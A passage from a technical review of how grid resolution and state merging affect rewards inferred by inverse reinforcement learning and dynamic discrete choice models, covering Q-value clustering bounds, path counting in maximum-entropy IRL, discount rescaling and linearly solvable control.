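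The constant C_H measures this curvature. For a one-step choice in which the demonstrator prefers left by θ and turns left with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when she turns left half the time and about 0.01 when she turns left 99 per cent of the time. When the curvature is low, quite different parameters fit almost equally well, so a small error from merging can change the best-fitting parameters a lot.

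Merging can also eliminate the curvature. Suppose a walker values shade and quiet at 1 each. At one fork the left path is shaded, at another it is quiet, and the right path is worth nothing at either. The Q-values at the two forks are identical, so clustering merges them with a Q-error of zero. If the walker visits both forks equally often, the coarse model's predicted preference for left in the merged cell is the average of the two parameters. Values of 2 for shade and 0 for quiet then fit as well as the true ones, so C_H is zero and the theorem no longer applies. The learner could have recovered both values from the separate forks. Geng and colleagues recommend minimising the Q-error and checking C_H numerically after merging.

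The supplement's proof leaves out a factor of ½ in the last step, so the 4 in the bound should be an 8. The bound is also very loose. In the earlier example, a cell contains two equally visited states with preferences of 0.5 and 1.5, and the learner recovers 0.945 instead of 1. If the preferences are written as 0.5θ and 1.5θ, with θ = 1, and each walk ends after one turn, the Q-error is 0.5 and the curvature near the true value is about 0.2. The corrected bound then allows an error of 4.5, about 80 times the actual error of 0.055. Changing the preferences to 0.75θ and 1.25θ reduces the actual error by about three quarters, but the bound by only 30 per cent.

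### Bias, variance and the number of cells

For a finite record, Geng and colleagues bound the parameter error by the sum of a bias term and a variance term. With m cells, k actions and rewards no larger than R, the bias term is

4/(C_H(1 − γ)) × [4(R + 1)/((1 − γ)(m^(1/k) − 1)) + e],

where e covers errors in estimating the Q-values and in clustering. More data do not reduce the rest of this term, but more cells do. The exponent 1/k appears because each state is represented by k Q-values, and covering a space of k dimensions with small clusters takes many of them. To get the same reduction that 100 cells give with two actions, a learner with five actions needs 100,000. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so irrelevant variables do not call for more cells.

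The variance term shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps and grows as the rarest cell-action pair becomes rarer. With m cells and k actions, that pair makes up at most 1/(mk) of the data, so adding cells eventually increases the variance.

The proof of the bias term uses an earlier bound on the squared error as if it were a bound on the error itself. Correcting this would require a square root, so the bound on the bias would fall more slowly as cells are added. Even as published, the formula is too loose for choosing the number of cells. With γ = 0.9, R = 1, two actions, 100 cells and a curvature of 0.25, the bias term exceeds 1,400 before e is counted.

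Simulations give a better idea of the actual errors. Geng and colleagues simulated a version of the bus problem with known parameters and measured the mean squared error of the estimates. They compared their clusters with cells that group states by their raw values, as an ordinary grid does.

| Number of cells | Clustering by Q-values | Clustering by raw state values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 | 5.254 |
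| 10 | 0.014 | 1.569 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Maximum likelihood without merging had an error of 0.199. With five cells, merging by raw values made the error 26 times as large, while merging by Q-values cut it to about a quarter. By 100 cells the advantage of Q-values was small in absolute terms, so the clustering method matters most when there are few cells. The error rises again in both columns at 1,000 cells, as expected from the variance term.

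These experiments show the bias more clearly than the variance. Geng and colleagues cut the data from 10,000 records to 1,000, and 100 cells gave a smaller error than 10 or 50 at every sample size. The error with 100 cells was 0.0010 for 10,000 records and 0.0013 for 1,000. The results also vary a lot between runs. Ten cells gave an error of 0.014 in the main experiment but 0.003 in a later one with almost no added noise.

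In that later experiment, Geng and colleagues tested how accurate the Q-values need to be by adding random noise with up to half the variance of the Q-values. The error rose from 0.0009 to 0.0042 with 100 cells and from 0.003 to 0.026 with 10, still well below the 0.199 for no merging. The method tolerates noise because it uses the estimated Q-values only to form the cells, then fits the reward in a separate step. Deep PQR, which computes the reward directly from its Q-values, had an error of 1.276.

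In another test, Geng and colleagues added a dummy variable that affected neither the rewards nor the movement of the real state variable. Clustering by Q-values merged states that differed only in the dummy, while clustering by raw values used up cells separating them.

They also applied the method to airlines' decisions about which routes between cities to enter. The true reward is unknown there, so they compared how well each clustering predicted held-out decisions. Clustering by Q-values predicted better for most airlines. This supports using these cells for prediction, but it does not show that the estimated rewards are right.

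The good results depend on conditions that many applications don't meet. The researcher must know the form of the reward and estimate only its parameters. The likelihood must be strongly concave (C_H > 0) for every candidate set of cells. The theory also requires the data to include every action in every cell. Rust's data don't, because his main sample contains only 60 engine replacements and the model has 90 cells. He could still estimate the model because it has very few parameters, which all the cells share. The known-reward experiments all use a small simulated problem with two actions, where the bias term is at its most favourable.

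### Evidence from other work on discretisation

Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan (2022), in *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling*, choose cells without estimating Q-values. They leave the main variable, such as mileage, unchanged and merge states according to the other variables. Starting from one group, the algorithm repeatedly makes the split that most improves a weighted sum of two log-likelihoods, one for the choices and one for the transitions. Both are computed from counts. Ideally, all states in a group end up with the same choice probabilities and the same transitions in and out. Such states can still differ in reward, as the two gates did, unless the form of the reward rules it out.

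Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan tested the algorithm on 400 simulated buses over 100 periods. Two of ten extra variables divided the buses' situations into four true groups. The table shows the estimated effect of mileage on utility when a bus had an even chance each period of moving to the next group. The true effect was −0.2.

| What differs between the true groups | 1 group allowed | 2 groups | 4 groups | 6 groups |
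|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost and mileage growth | −0.123 | −0.182 | −0.199 | −0.199 |
| Replacement cost only | −0.170 | −0.096 | −0.201 | −0.201 |
| Mileage growth only | −0.174 | −0.236 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

Four groups recover the true value, and using six does not make the estimate worse with this much data. But in the last two rows, two groups give a worse estimate than one, so adding groups does not always improve the estimate. The last row also shows a 13 per cent bias from ignoring variables that affect only the transitions.

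Econometricians have studied a related error that comes from merging people instead of states. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2021), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, sort individuals into groups with K-means and then fit a model with separate effects for each group. They analyse populations that vary continuously, where any grouping is an approximation, and propose a rule for choosing the number of groups from the data. In *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025), the bias has one part proportional to 1/K², where K is the number of groups, and another proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of observations per person. Doubling the number of groups cuts the first part to a quarter, just as halving the spread of preferences did in the one-cell example, but leaves the second part unchanged.

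The usual confidence intervals do not account for bias from grouping. *Inference after discretizing time-varying unobserved heterogeneity* (2024) justifies them only if the number of groups grows fast enough with the sample size, at a rate that depends on how many dimensions the unobserved differences have. A learner could test whether the same rate works for rewards inferred on merged states, which these results do not directly cover.

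A learner can also avoid dividing the state space into cells. *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models Using Smoothing and Sieve Methods* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2019) approximates the value function with smooth functions and reports that this is fast and accurate. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) gives an estimator for continuous states that needs no model of the transitions.

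### A procedure for choosing the number

The following procedure suits a learner that knows the form of the reward and can estimate Q-values:

1. Express the reward's parameters in units that do not depend on the cells, such as cost per mile.
2. Set aside some complete trajectories for testing. Estimate the Q-values from the rest.
3. Form clusters of several sizes, doubling each time, for example 25, 50, 100 and 200. For each size, record the Q-error and the number of observations for the rarest action in each cell. Rule out sizes that leave important actions almost unobserved, unless the cells share enough parameters to make up for it.
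4. Fit the reward at each size and calculate the curvature of the average log-likelihood in every direction. If it is close to zero in some direction, split cells that combine different features, even if their Q-values agree.
5. Compare how well each fitted model predicts the actions in the test trajectories.
6. Choose the smallest size beyond which the test score stops improving and the parameters change by less than their standard errors.

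The comparison in step 5 should leave out the likelihood of the transitions, because it is not comparable across grids. When Rust moved to finer cells, his full log-likelihood for the newer buses fell from −2,708 to −3,994 because more of the recorded moves fell into improbable categories, although both grids fitted the data almost equally well. Geng and colleagues suggest AIC or BIC, scores that penalise the log-likelihood for each fitted parameter. But the number of reward parameters is the same however many cells are used, so the penalty changes only if it also counts something that grows with the number of cells, such as the transition probabilities.

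The successive estimates also indicate how much bias remains. If the bias is proportional to 1/K², each doubling of K should change the estimate by about a quarter as much as the previous doubling did, and the remaining bias is about a third of the latest change. Suppose a parameter moves from 1.72 to 1.90 and then to 1.945 as the number of cells goes from 25 to 50 to 100. The second change, 0.045, is a quarter of the first, 0.18, so about 0.015 of bias remains. If the changes do not shrink in this way, the learner should not extrapolate.

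When the learner has a usable model of the fine transitions, it can check the procedure by simulation. It uses the fitted reward to simulate choices on fine states, with as many trajectories as in the real record, then clusters the states and fits the reward again. It repeats these steps many times. The average difference between the recovered parameters and those used in the simulation estimates the bias, and the spread of the recovered parameters estimates the variance. The simulation assumes that the fine states include everything the demonstrator responds to, so it cannot detect errors from a missing variable.

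## How grid resolution changes a maximum-entropy reward

Rust could halve his mileage cells without changing the maintenance supervisor's options. In a courtyard, however, the grid also determines which moves the walker can make, how many steps a route takes and how many routes the model counts. Refining the grid therefore changes the decision problem, and the fitted reward can change even with unlimited data.

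### The usual procedure

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a model in which, for deterministic moves, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(its total reward). On continuous data, a learner typically applies it as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the space and replace each recorded position with its cell.
2. Decide which cell each action leads to, and compute the features of each cell.
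3. Add up the features of the visited cells in the record.
4. For a trial reward, work backwards from a fixed horizon, starting with Z = 1 in every cell. At each earlier step, set Z(c) = Σ exp(r(c)) Z(c′), summed over the actions, where c′ is the cell that the action leads to. An action's probability is its share of this sum.
5. Follow these probabilities forwards from the start to get the expected visits, and fit the reward weights by matching feature totals.

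The logarithm of Z is the undiscounted soft value function. If every reward is zero, Z(c) is the number of paths of the chosen length that start in c.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Their states were more than 300,000 road segments from a map. Later work also uses the model on open ground. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020), for example, lays a two-dimensional grid over a scene and computes each cell's reward from its features. The researcher has to choose the size of these cells, since it isn't set by a map.

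### Counting paths

Suppose a walker can cross a courtyard by a corridor one cell wide or by an open square. Crossing the square takes n steps east and n steps north, in any order, so there are C(2n,n) = (2n)!/(n!)² shortest paths. The corridor also takes 2n steps but has only one path. Moves are deterministic, there is no discounting, and the horizon leaves time only for the shortest paths. The walker has no preference between the two routes and takes each half the time.

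Let R be the total reward for crossing the square, compared with zero for the corridor. The model gives the square a probability of

C(2n,n) exp(R) / (C(2n,n) exp(R) + 1),

which equals ½ only if R = −log C(2n,n). The table shows what happens as the learner divides the same square into smaller cells.

| n | Paths through the square | Predicted use of the square if R = 0 | Fitted R |
|---|---|---|---|
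| 2 | 6 | 86% | −1.79 |
| 4 | 70 | 98.6% | −4.25 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 99.99% | −9.46 |

The inferred aversion more than doubles with each of these refinements and grows without limit. More demonstrations would not help, because each fitted reward already matches the walker's choices exactly. The entropy bonus adds value for the variety of routes in the square, so the learner has to assign the square a spurious penalty to cancel it.

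Ziebart and colleagues deliberately gave equally rewarding paths equal probabilities. They contrast their model with an older one in which each action's probability depends on the value of the best route that follows it. If two of three equally good paths share their first road, the older model gives those two 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent. In the courtyard, the older model would correctly infer indifference on every grid, because it compares only the best route on each side.

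On held-out taxi trips, however, the path-based model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for the older model. This is only weak evidence for counting paths on a grid, because the branches in a road network are real roads and the researchers here compared each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

An experiment suggests that people don't count similar paths separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) asked online participants to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group of 37 saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there, and 41 per cent chose the left. A model that counts every path separately predicted 23 per cent, which was inconsistent with the data. The paper's model gives less weight to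 paths that resemble others, and it predicted 47.5 per cent, which was consistent with the data.

A learner that counted paths would infer from the second group's choices that the left route was worth 0.73 more than each route on the right, while the first group's choices imply that it was worth 0.10 less. The experiment had only 37 people, so it cannot rule out a weaker effect of path counts.

Path counting also affects walks without a fixed horizon. Suppose a walk continues until it reaches a goal and every step has the same penalty. On a large open grid with four moves, the number of paths grows nearly fourfold with each extra step, so the sum of exp(reward) over all paths is finite only if the penalty per step is at least about log 4, or 1.39. Ziebart and colleagues note that this sum can diverge even when every reward is negative, but that it must converge at the fitted weights if the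 demonstrations end after finitely many steps. The fitted penalty per step therefore cannot fall much below 1.39, however small the cells are. The total penalty for walking a metre is then at least about 1.39 with 1-metre cells, 2.77 with 50-centimetre cells and 5.55 with 25-centimetre cells.

### Discounts and horizons measured in steps

With γ = 0.9, a bench ten steps away counts for 0.35 of its reward. If the cells become half as wide, the bench is 20 steps away and counts for 0.12. To discount the same distance by the same amount, the learner must replace γ with its square root, 0.949. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the general rule that the discount factor for a step of duration δt is γ raised to the power δt.

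If the learner leaves γ at 0.9, a bench ten original steps away needs a reward 2.87 times as large to produce the same attraction, and a bench five original steps away needs one 1.69 times as large. No single rescaling of the reward corrects both, so the learner will infer that the walker especially values distant benches.

A fixed horizon can fail more abruptly. A 15-metre walk takes 30 steps on 50-centimetre cells and 60 steps on 25-centimetre cells, so with a 40-step horizon the destination is reachable only on the coarser grid.

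Published comparisons between grids don't always adjust the discount. *Density Matching Reward Learning* (2016) uses trajectories of 8 steps on a 16-by-16 grid and 16 steps on a 32-by-32 grid, with γ = 0.95 for both. A reward is discounted to 0.66 of its value after 8 steps and 0.44 after 16. Using the same γ is reasonable for two separate problems, but a reader who treats the larger grid as a finer version of the smaller one would be comparing demonstrators with different horizons.

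A discount tuned separately for each grid can predict the expert's actions better and still distort the reward, as happens with the benches. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 on four tasks. For every amount of data, a linear-programming method reproduced the expert's actions best with a factor below 0.99. A maximum-entropy method gave similar results when they varied its horizon. They explain that a shorter horizon reduces overfitting because it allows fewer distinct optimal policies. But they scored the methods by wrongly predicted actions, so their results don't show whether a shorter horizon recovers a more accurate reward.

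### Rewards and entropy per step

Suppose the walker's reward on wet ground is −4 per metre. A step across it then has a reward of −2 on 50-centimetre cells and −1 on 25-centimetre cells. Tallec and colleagues handle this scaling by multiplying the reward per unit of time by the duration of a step. A one-off reward, such as for reaching a bench, should not change with cell size.

Only some of the quantities in the taxi model depend on how the map divides roads. The model describes a route partly by the miles driven on each type of road, which stay the same if the map divides a road more finely. But it also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which Ziebart and colleagues say helps to discourage routes with many short roads. If a new edition of the map split a road into 20 segments instead of 10, the total penalty for the same drive would rise by 14 seconds.

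Shorter steps also reduce the difference in value between good and bad actions, because a wrong move does little harm before the agent can choose again. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for smooth deterministic dynamics, Q(s,a) differs from V(s) by an amount proportional to the duration of the step, so all actions in a state approach the same Q-value as steps shrink. Dividing this difference by the duration gives a quantity that still separates good actions from bad ones in the limit.

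As the differences in value shrink, a soft-optimal walker with a fixed entropy weight chooses more nearly at random. Suppose she can step towards a bench or away from it, and each metre closer raises her value by 2. The table shows her expected net progress towards the bench after she has walked 10 metres in total. In the last column, the entropy weight halves each time the step length halves.

| Step | Gap in Q-values | Steps towards the bench, weight 1 | Net progress, weight 1 | Net progress, rescaled weight |
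|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 2 | 88% | 7.6 m | 7.6 m |
| 25 cm | 1 | 73% | 4.6 m | 7.6 m |
| 12.5 cm | 0.5 | 62% | 2.4 m | 7.6 m |

If the entropy weight stays at 1, a learner that sees a demonstrator make steady progress has to double the reward it assigns to each metre whenever it halves the time step. Halving the weight along with the step avoids this. The demonstrator then makes twice as many choices per minute, each with half the entropy bonus, so shortening the step by itself no longer increases the bonus per minute.

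Many programs fix the entropy weight at 1. To get the policy for a different weight, the learner can divide every reward by that weight. With a weight of ½, a penalty of 1 per step becomes 2, and a one-off reward of 5 becomes 10. The learner must then multiply the fitted rewards by ½ before comparing them with those from the coarser grid.

Rescaling the entropy weight does not remove the path-counting error. The walker is indifferent to the square, but the inferred aversion to it is 1.79 with a weight of 1 at n = 2, 2.12 with a weight of ½ at n = 4, and 2.37 with a weight of ¼ at n = 8. It approaches 2.77 as the cells shrink.

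### Cells that are too wide or too small

Suppose a strip of wet ground 30 centimetres wide crosses the walker's path, and the learner takes each cell's features from its centre. With 1-metre cells, the strip covers a centre in about 30 per cent of possible grid positions. In those cases the model treats a full metre of the path as wet, and otherwise it treats the whole path as dry. Averaging wetness over each cell prevents this jump between a metre of wet path and none, but the model still leaves out movements within a cell.

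How narrow the cells need to be depends on how quickly the walker's preferences change with position. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, make this precise for an expert who always takes the best action. Their method fits a smooth reward on an interval and checks at a finite set of points that the expert's action is best. Let β be the smallest margin by which that action beats the alternatives, for a reward of standard size, and let ρ limit how fast the margin changes with position. If every position lies within a distance c of a checked point, the guarantee requires

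cρ < β.

For example, if the margin is at least 0.1 and changes by at most 2 per metre, c must be below 5 centimetres. Errors in the estimated transitions lower this limit. The theorem does not cover maximum-entropy fits, but a coarser grid can hide places where the best action changes in those fits too. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no grid, though it also requires limits on how fast costs and transitions can vary.

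Very small cells leave the learner without data. Xu and colleagues use a formula for the chance that a state appears at least once among N samples spread evenly over |S| states:

1 − (1 − 1/|S|)^N.

If 1,000 samples fall independently and uniformly across a grid, the chance that a given cell receives at least one is almost 100 per cent with 100 cells, 92 per cent with 400, 46 per cent with 1,600 and 14 per cent with 6,400. Real walkers keep to a few routes, so they leave even more cells empty.

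If a reachable cell has no recorded visits and has its own reward weight, training lowers its reward without limit. This happens because the model always predicts some visits to the cell, so every update lowers the reward further. A penalty on large weights stops the decline, but the penalty then determines how low the reward goes. On a fine enough grid, the reward map makes the walker appear to strongly dislike every spot it happened to miss. If cells instead share weights for features such as wetness, the visited cells determine the rewards of the unvisited ones.

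Methods that start from action frequencies in each cell also perform worse when data are sparse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) reports that such a method gave much more variable results than maximum-entropy inference when there were few trajectories.

### Moves that the grid adds or forbids

If a learner computes transitions from the centre of each grid cell, its model can wrongly keep the demonstrator in the same cell. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) found this in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, using a simulated pendulum whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. Their coarsest grid divided each of these into 10 intervals. On that grid, with a time step of 0.2 seconds, the modelled pendulum often stayed in its cell when it should have moved to another.

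The size of the cells explains why. A pendulum that starts at the centre of one of the slowest cells, at 0.6 radians per second, turns about 0.12 radians in 0.2 seconds, but it needs to turn 0.31 to reach the next angle. In that time, gravity and the maximum torque together can change its velocity by at most 0.6 radians per second, only just enough to reach the edge of its velocity interval.

Letting the pendulum move to any adjacent cell would cause the opposite error. Stocking and colleagues point out that it could then move to a larger angle while swinging rapidly towards a smaller one. They instead simulate the true motion from the centre of each cell for a fixed time.

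Averaging over all positions in a cell avoids trapping, but it makes crossing times random, as it did with the gravel and mud. Suppose that the walker moves exactly 25 centimetres per step along a straight path. With 1-metre cells, the coarse model gives her a ¼ chance of leaving the cell at each step. After 40 steps she has gone exactly 10 metres. The model is right on average, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 2.7 metres. With 50-centimetre cells the standard deviation is 1.6 metres. In general, the variance of this artificial diffusion is

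distance walked × (cell width − step length).

Artificial diffusion can hide a walker's aversion to puddles. Suppose a short path beside a puddle gives her 2 more units of reward than a detour. She takes the short path 88 per cent of the time and never gets wet, but the model gives that path a 50 per cent chance of leading into the puddle. If the value of the shorter route is fixed correctly in the learner, it can match her choices only by setting the puddle's penalty to zero.

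Diffusion also makes deterministic motion look random, so the simple formula for path probabilities is no longer exact. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness barely affects behaviour. That assumption fails near a puddle if the model predicts that the walker will fall in.

A grid with only north, south, east and west moves also distorts distances. A straight 10-metre diagonal becomes a staircase 14.1 metres long, however small the cells. If the true reward is −1 per metre walked and the walker is indifferent between a 10-metre route along the grid lines and a 10-metre diagonal, then, leaving path counts aside, the learner must give the diagonal a spurious bonus of 4.1 to match that indifference.

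Allowing diagonal moves, counted at their true length, reduces the worst distortion in path length from 41 to 8 per cent. If the learner instead counts a diagonal move as the same length as a straight one, it underestimates diagonal distances and treats a 10-metre diagonal as only 7.1 metres.

### Experiments at several resolutions

Stocking and colleagues compared grids of 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 cells, each with several time steps. They assumed the demonstrator's reward was known and used a maximum-entropy likelihood to infer which region of states she was avoiding. They generated 65 five-second demonstrations in continuous space and considered 100 candidate regions of equal size, which stayed the same on every grid.

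Finer grids gave better predictions of the pendulum's final state, but going beyond 900 cells helped little. Shorter time steps made these predictions worse, especially on coarse grids, because every transition rounds the position to a cell. The inferred constraints were less sensitive to the grid. With a suitable time step, the true region was among the five most likely after nine demonstrations on every grid. The choice of time step mattered less with at least 400 cells. Changing the number of available torques made little difference.

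These results are encouraging for finding forbidden regions, but ranking 100 candidates is easier than estimating a reward, because an error that adds the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A reward estimate must have the right size as well as the right order.

Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward errors directly. They treated the observed policy as an optimal one in which some actions may be wrong, rather than using a soft-optimal model. Their agent moved about a unit square in steps of 0.2, with random noise. The true reward was 1 in the top right corner (4 per cent of the area) and 0 elsewhere. They built the reward from smooth bumps, using more bumps on finer grids. The table gives the average absolute error per cell, first with a correct policy and then with wrong actions in four cells.

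| Grid | Bumps in the reward | Error, correct policy | Error, four wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 25 | 0.1563 | 0.1571 |
| 20 by 20 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.1383 |
| 30 by 30 | 225 | 0.0799 | 0.1074 |

Dong and Wang attribute the improvement mainly to the smaller share of wrong actions on finer grids. That cannot explain why the error also halves for the correct policy. The extra bumps may have helped, since a reward with 225 adjustable parts can fit a sharp corner better than one with 25. All six errors are larger than the 0.04 that a reward of zero everywhere would give. The agent's step stays at 0.2 on every grid, so the discount factor needs no adjustment, which is useful for studying resolution.

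### A resolution sweep

To find out how much of a fitted reward comes from the grid, a learner can fit it at several resolutions:

1. Keep the raw tracks, the test tracks and the physical definitions of the features the same throughout. Use the same number of reward parameters on every grid.
2. Halve the cell width at least twice with the time step fixed. Then halve the time step with the cell width fixed. Changing both together makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference.
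3. Whenever the time step changes, rescale the quantities in the table below.
4. Convert the results to physical units, such as reward per metre. Compare total rewards for routes with the same start, end and duration, because potential shaping cannot change the differences between them.
5. Repeat one fit with the grid shifted by half a cell, and another with the grid rotated by 45 degrees.
6. Simulate a walker in continuous space who is indifferent between several routes, and run the whole procedure on her tracks. Any preference that it finds is an artefact.

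| Quantity | Original step | Half the step |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | γ | √γ |
| Horizon | T steps | 2T steps |
| Running reward per step | r | r/2 |
| One-off reward | g | g |
| Entropy weight | 1 | ½ |

Different errors leave different patterns in the results:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Open areas look worse on finer grids | Path counting |
| All rewards change by the same factor | Reward or entropy weight not rescaled |
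| Distant features gain value relative to near ones | Discount factor not rescaled |
| The reward near a small feature changes when the grid shifts | Cells wider than the feature |
| Diagonal routes gain or lose value when the grid rotates | Missing or wrongly priced diagonal moves |
| Cells without visits become strongly negative | Too little data per cell |
| The model predicts accidents that the record lacks, and fewer of them with smaller cells | Artificial diffusion |

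A reward can be stable across resolutions and still be wrong. With a rescaled entropy weight, the aversion to the open square settles near 2.77. It should be zero, but one would discover this only by simulating an indifferent walker.

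## Methods whose reward settles as the grid is refined

Linearly solvable control can avoid the spurious aversion to open squares. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from how the system would move without control. The total penalty for a given movement is the same however many time steps the learner uses.

### Control as a departure from passive motion

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, built an inference method on this model. Each state x has a cost q(x), which is a reward with the sign reversed. The passive dynamics p(x′|x) give the probability of each next state when nobody steers. The demonstrator can choose any next-state probabilities π(x′|x) that avoid moves impossible under p, and she pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p. Her cost per step is therefore

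q(x) + D(π(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)).

In continuous time, passive motion consists of drift plus noise of strength σ, and the demonstrator adds a push u. Over a short step of duration h, the push shifts the average next position by hu, while the noise gives it a variance of σ²h. The divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions is then

(hu)²/(2σ²h) = hu²/(2σ²).

Suppose a walker pushes herself along at 1 metre per second and σ is 1. Her control cost is 0.05 per step with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.005 with steps of 0.01 seconds, which is 0.5 per second in both cases. An entropy bonus for choosing among four moves, however, would be worth up to 13.9 per second with the longer steps and up to 139 with the shorter ones. The learner also scales the state cost by the step length h, so it is hq(x) per step. Dvijotham and Todorov report that the error from dividing time into steps vanishes as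 h approaches zero.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, and define the desirability of x as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). The optimal demonstrator weights each passive move by the desirability of its destination:

π(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y), summed over the next states y.

If the walk ends at a goal, the desirabilities satisfy

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), summed over the next states x′.

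This equation is linear in z, so someone who knows the costs can find the optimal policy by solving a single system of linear equations. If the walk never ends and the demonstrator minimises her average cost, the left side becomes λz(x), where −log λ is that average cost.

Dvijotham and Todorov showed that maximum-entropy inference is the special case of their model in which all passive moves are equally likely. On an open grid with four moves, each passive step has probability ¼, so a cost of q in their model corresponds to a penalty of q + log 4, or q + 1.39, in the model of Ziebart and colleagues. This is why the fitted penalty in the latter model could not fall much below 1.39 per step. Path counting also stops being a problem if passive motion is as likely to enter the open square as the corridor, because the routes through the square then have the same total probability on every grid.

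According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), the model's key restriction is that noise and control must act in the same directions. The model therefore does not apply to a boat that the wind pushes sideways but whose engine only pushes it forwards.

### From visits to values to costs

To infer the costs, Dvijotham and Todorov first estimate v. Let a(x) be the number of recorded moves into state x and b(x) the number out of it. Apart from a term that does not depend on v, the negative log-likelihood of the record is

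L(v) = Σ a(x)v(x) + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)),

where the outer sums run over states x and the inner one over next states x′. This function is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. At the minimum, the predicted number of arrivals in each state equals the recorded number. The learner never has to compute an optimal policy for a trial reward, as maximum-entropy inference does at every update. In a grid-world test where the two approaches gave the same result, maximum-entropy inference took about 20 times as long.

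The linear equation then gives the cost. For a walk that ends at a goal,

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

Suppose a walker, left to drift, would be equally likely to spend the next minute in sun or shade, wherever she is now, but she chooses shade 80 per cent of the time. Shade is therefore four times as desirable as sun, and their values differ by log 4, or 1.39. The passive probabilities are the same from both places, so the logarithm in the formula is also the same, and the reward for a minute in the sun is 1.39 lower than for a minute in the shade.

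Dvijotham and Todorov state that the policy determines the cost uniquely in this framework. This relies on assuming that the control cost is known and that the rest of the cost depends only on the state. Even then, uniqueness can fail on a grid where every move goes north, south, east or west. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move goes from one colour to the other. Adding 1 to v on all the black squares then leaves every choice probability unchanged, but raises the cost of black squares by 1 and lowers the cost of white ones by 1. Normally distributed noise avoids this problem because the walker can also stay close to where she is.

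The same grid-world test used a conventional decision problem, which the method could only approximate. With exact visit frequencies, the inferred policy's cost was 6 per cent above that of the best policy on a grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on a grid of size 40. These figures do not show whether the inferred cost itself settles, because the discount factor was 0.5 per step at every grid size and the scores measured only policies.

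With limited data, the choice of representation matters more. In another experiment, the demonstrator kept a pendulum moving at constant speed, and the learner had 12,000 recorded transitions. Giving every state its own value worked poorly. With ten smooth, bump-shaped functions, the algorithm recovered the value function quite accurately once it had adjusted their positions and shapes.

Smoothing matters more as the time step h shrinks, because the formula returns hq, which the learner must divide by h. An isolated error of 0.05 in one state's value can change its inferred cost by up to 0.5 per second when h is 0.1 and by up to 5 per second when h is 0.01. Errors that vary smoothly between neighbouring states mostly cancel. The inferred cost therefore settles only if the estimate of v improves fast enough as h shrinks.

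### Coarse bases from diffusion

Ha and Choi (2016), in *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, use this model with coarse states that come from the passive motion. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample states from the continuous space and use normal distributions to compute the passive probabilities of moving between them.
2. Build coarse and fine basis functions from these probabilities.
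3. Fit the value function using only the coarse functions.
4. Add fine functions in places that the demonstrations visit often, and fit again.
5. Convert the resulting policy into continuous controls, updating them as the robot moves.

For the first step, Ha and Choi cite a result that the optimal solution of the sampled problem converges to the continuous one as the number of states grows and h approaches zero. The sample spacing and h have to shrink together. Suppose σ is 1, h is 0.1 and the samples lie 1 metre apart along a line. A passive step should have a variance of 0.1 square metres, but the nearest samples are so far away that the modelled variance is only 0.013. If the learner reduces h to 0.01 without adding samples, the modelled walker practically stops moving. A typical passive step has length σ√h, so a learner that halves the spacing should divide h by four to keep the step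 length in proportion to the spacing.

The second step relies on passive motion blurring the differences between starting points. After one step, a drifting walker is still near her starting point. After 255 steps, she could be almost anywhere in the surrounding rooms, and walkers who started near each other have almost the same distribution over positions, so a few functions are enough to describe all these distributions. At level j, the diffusion-wavelet algorithm takes the distributions after 2ʲ − 1 steps and finds a small set of smooth, localised functions that reproduces them within a chosen tolerance. It stores the detail lost between one level and the next in oscillating functions called wavelets.

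Ha and Choi call each bump an "abstract state", but unlike cells, bumps can overlap. In the third step, the learner writes v as a weighted sum of bumps and minimises L(v) over the weights. L(v) uses the passive probabilities between the original samples, so the method never averages transitions within a cell. The coarse bumps limit only which value functions the learner can represent, and the formula for q still gives every sampled state its own cost. The bumps depend only on passive motion, so the learner can build them before it knows the reward. However, a wide bump cannot represent a sharp change in value at the edge of a puddle.

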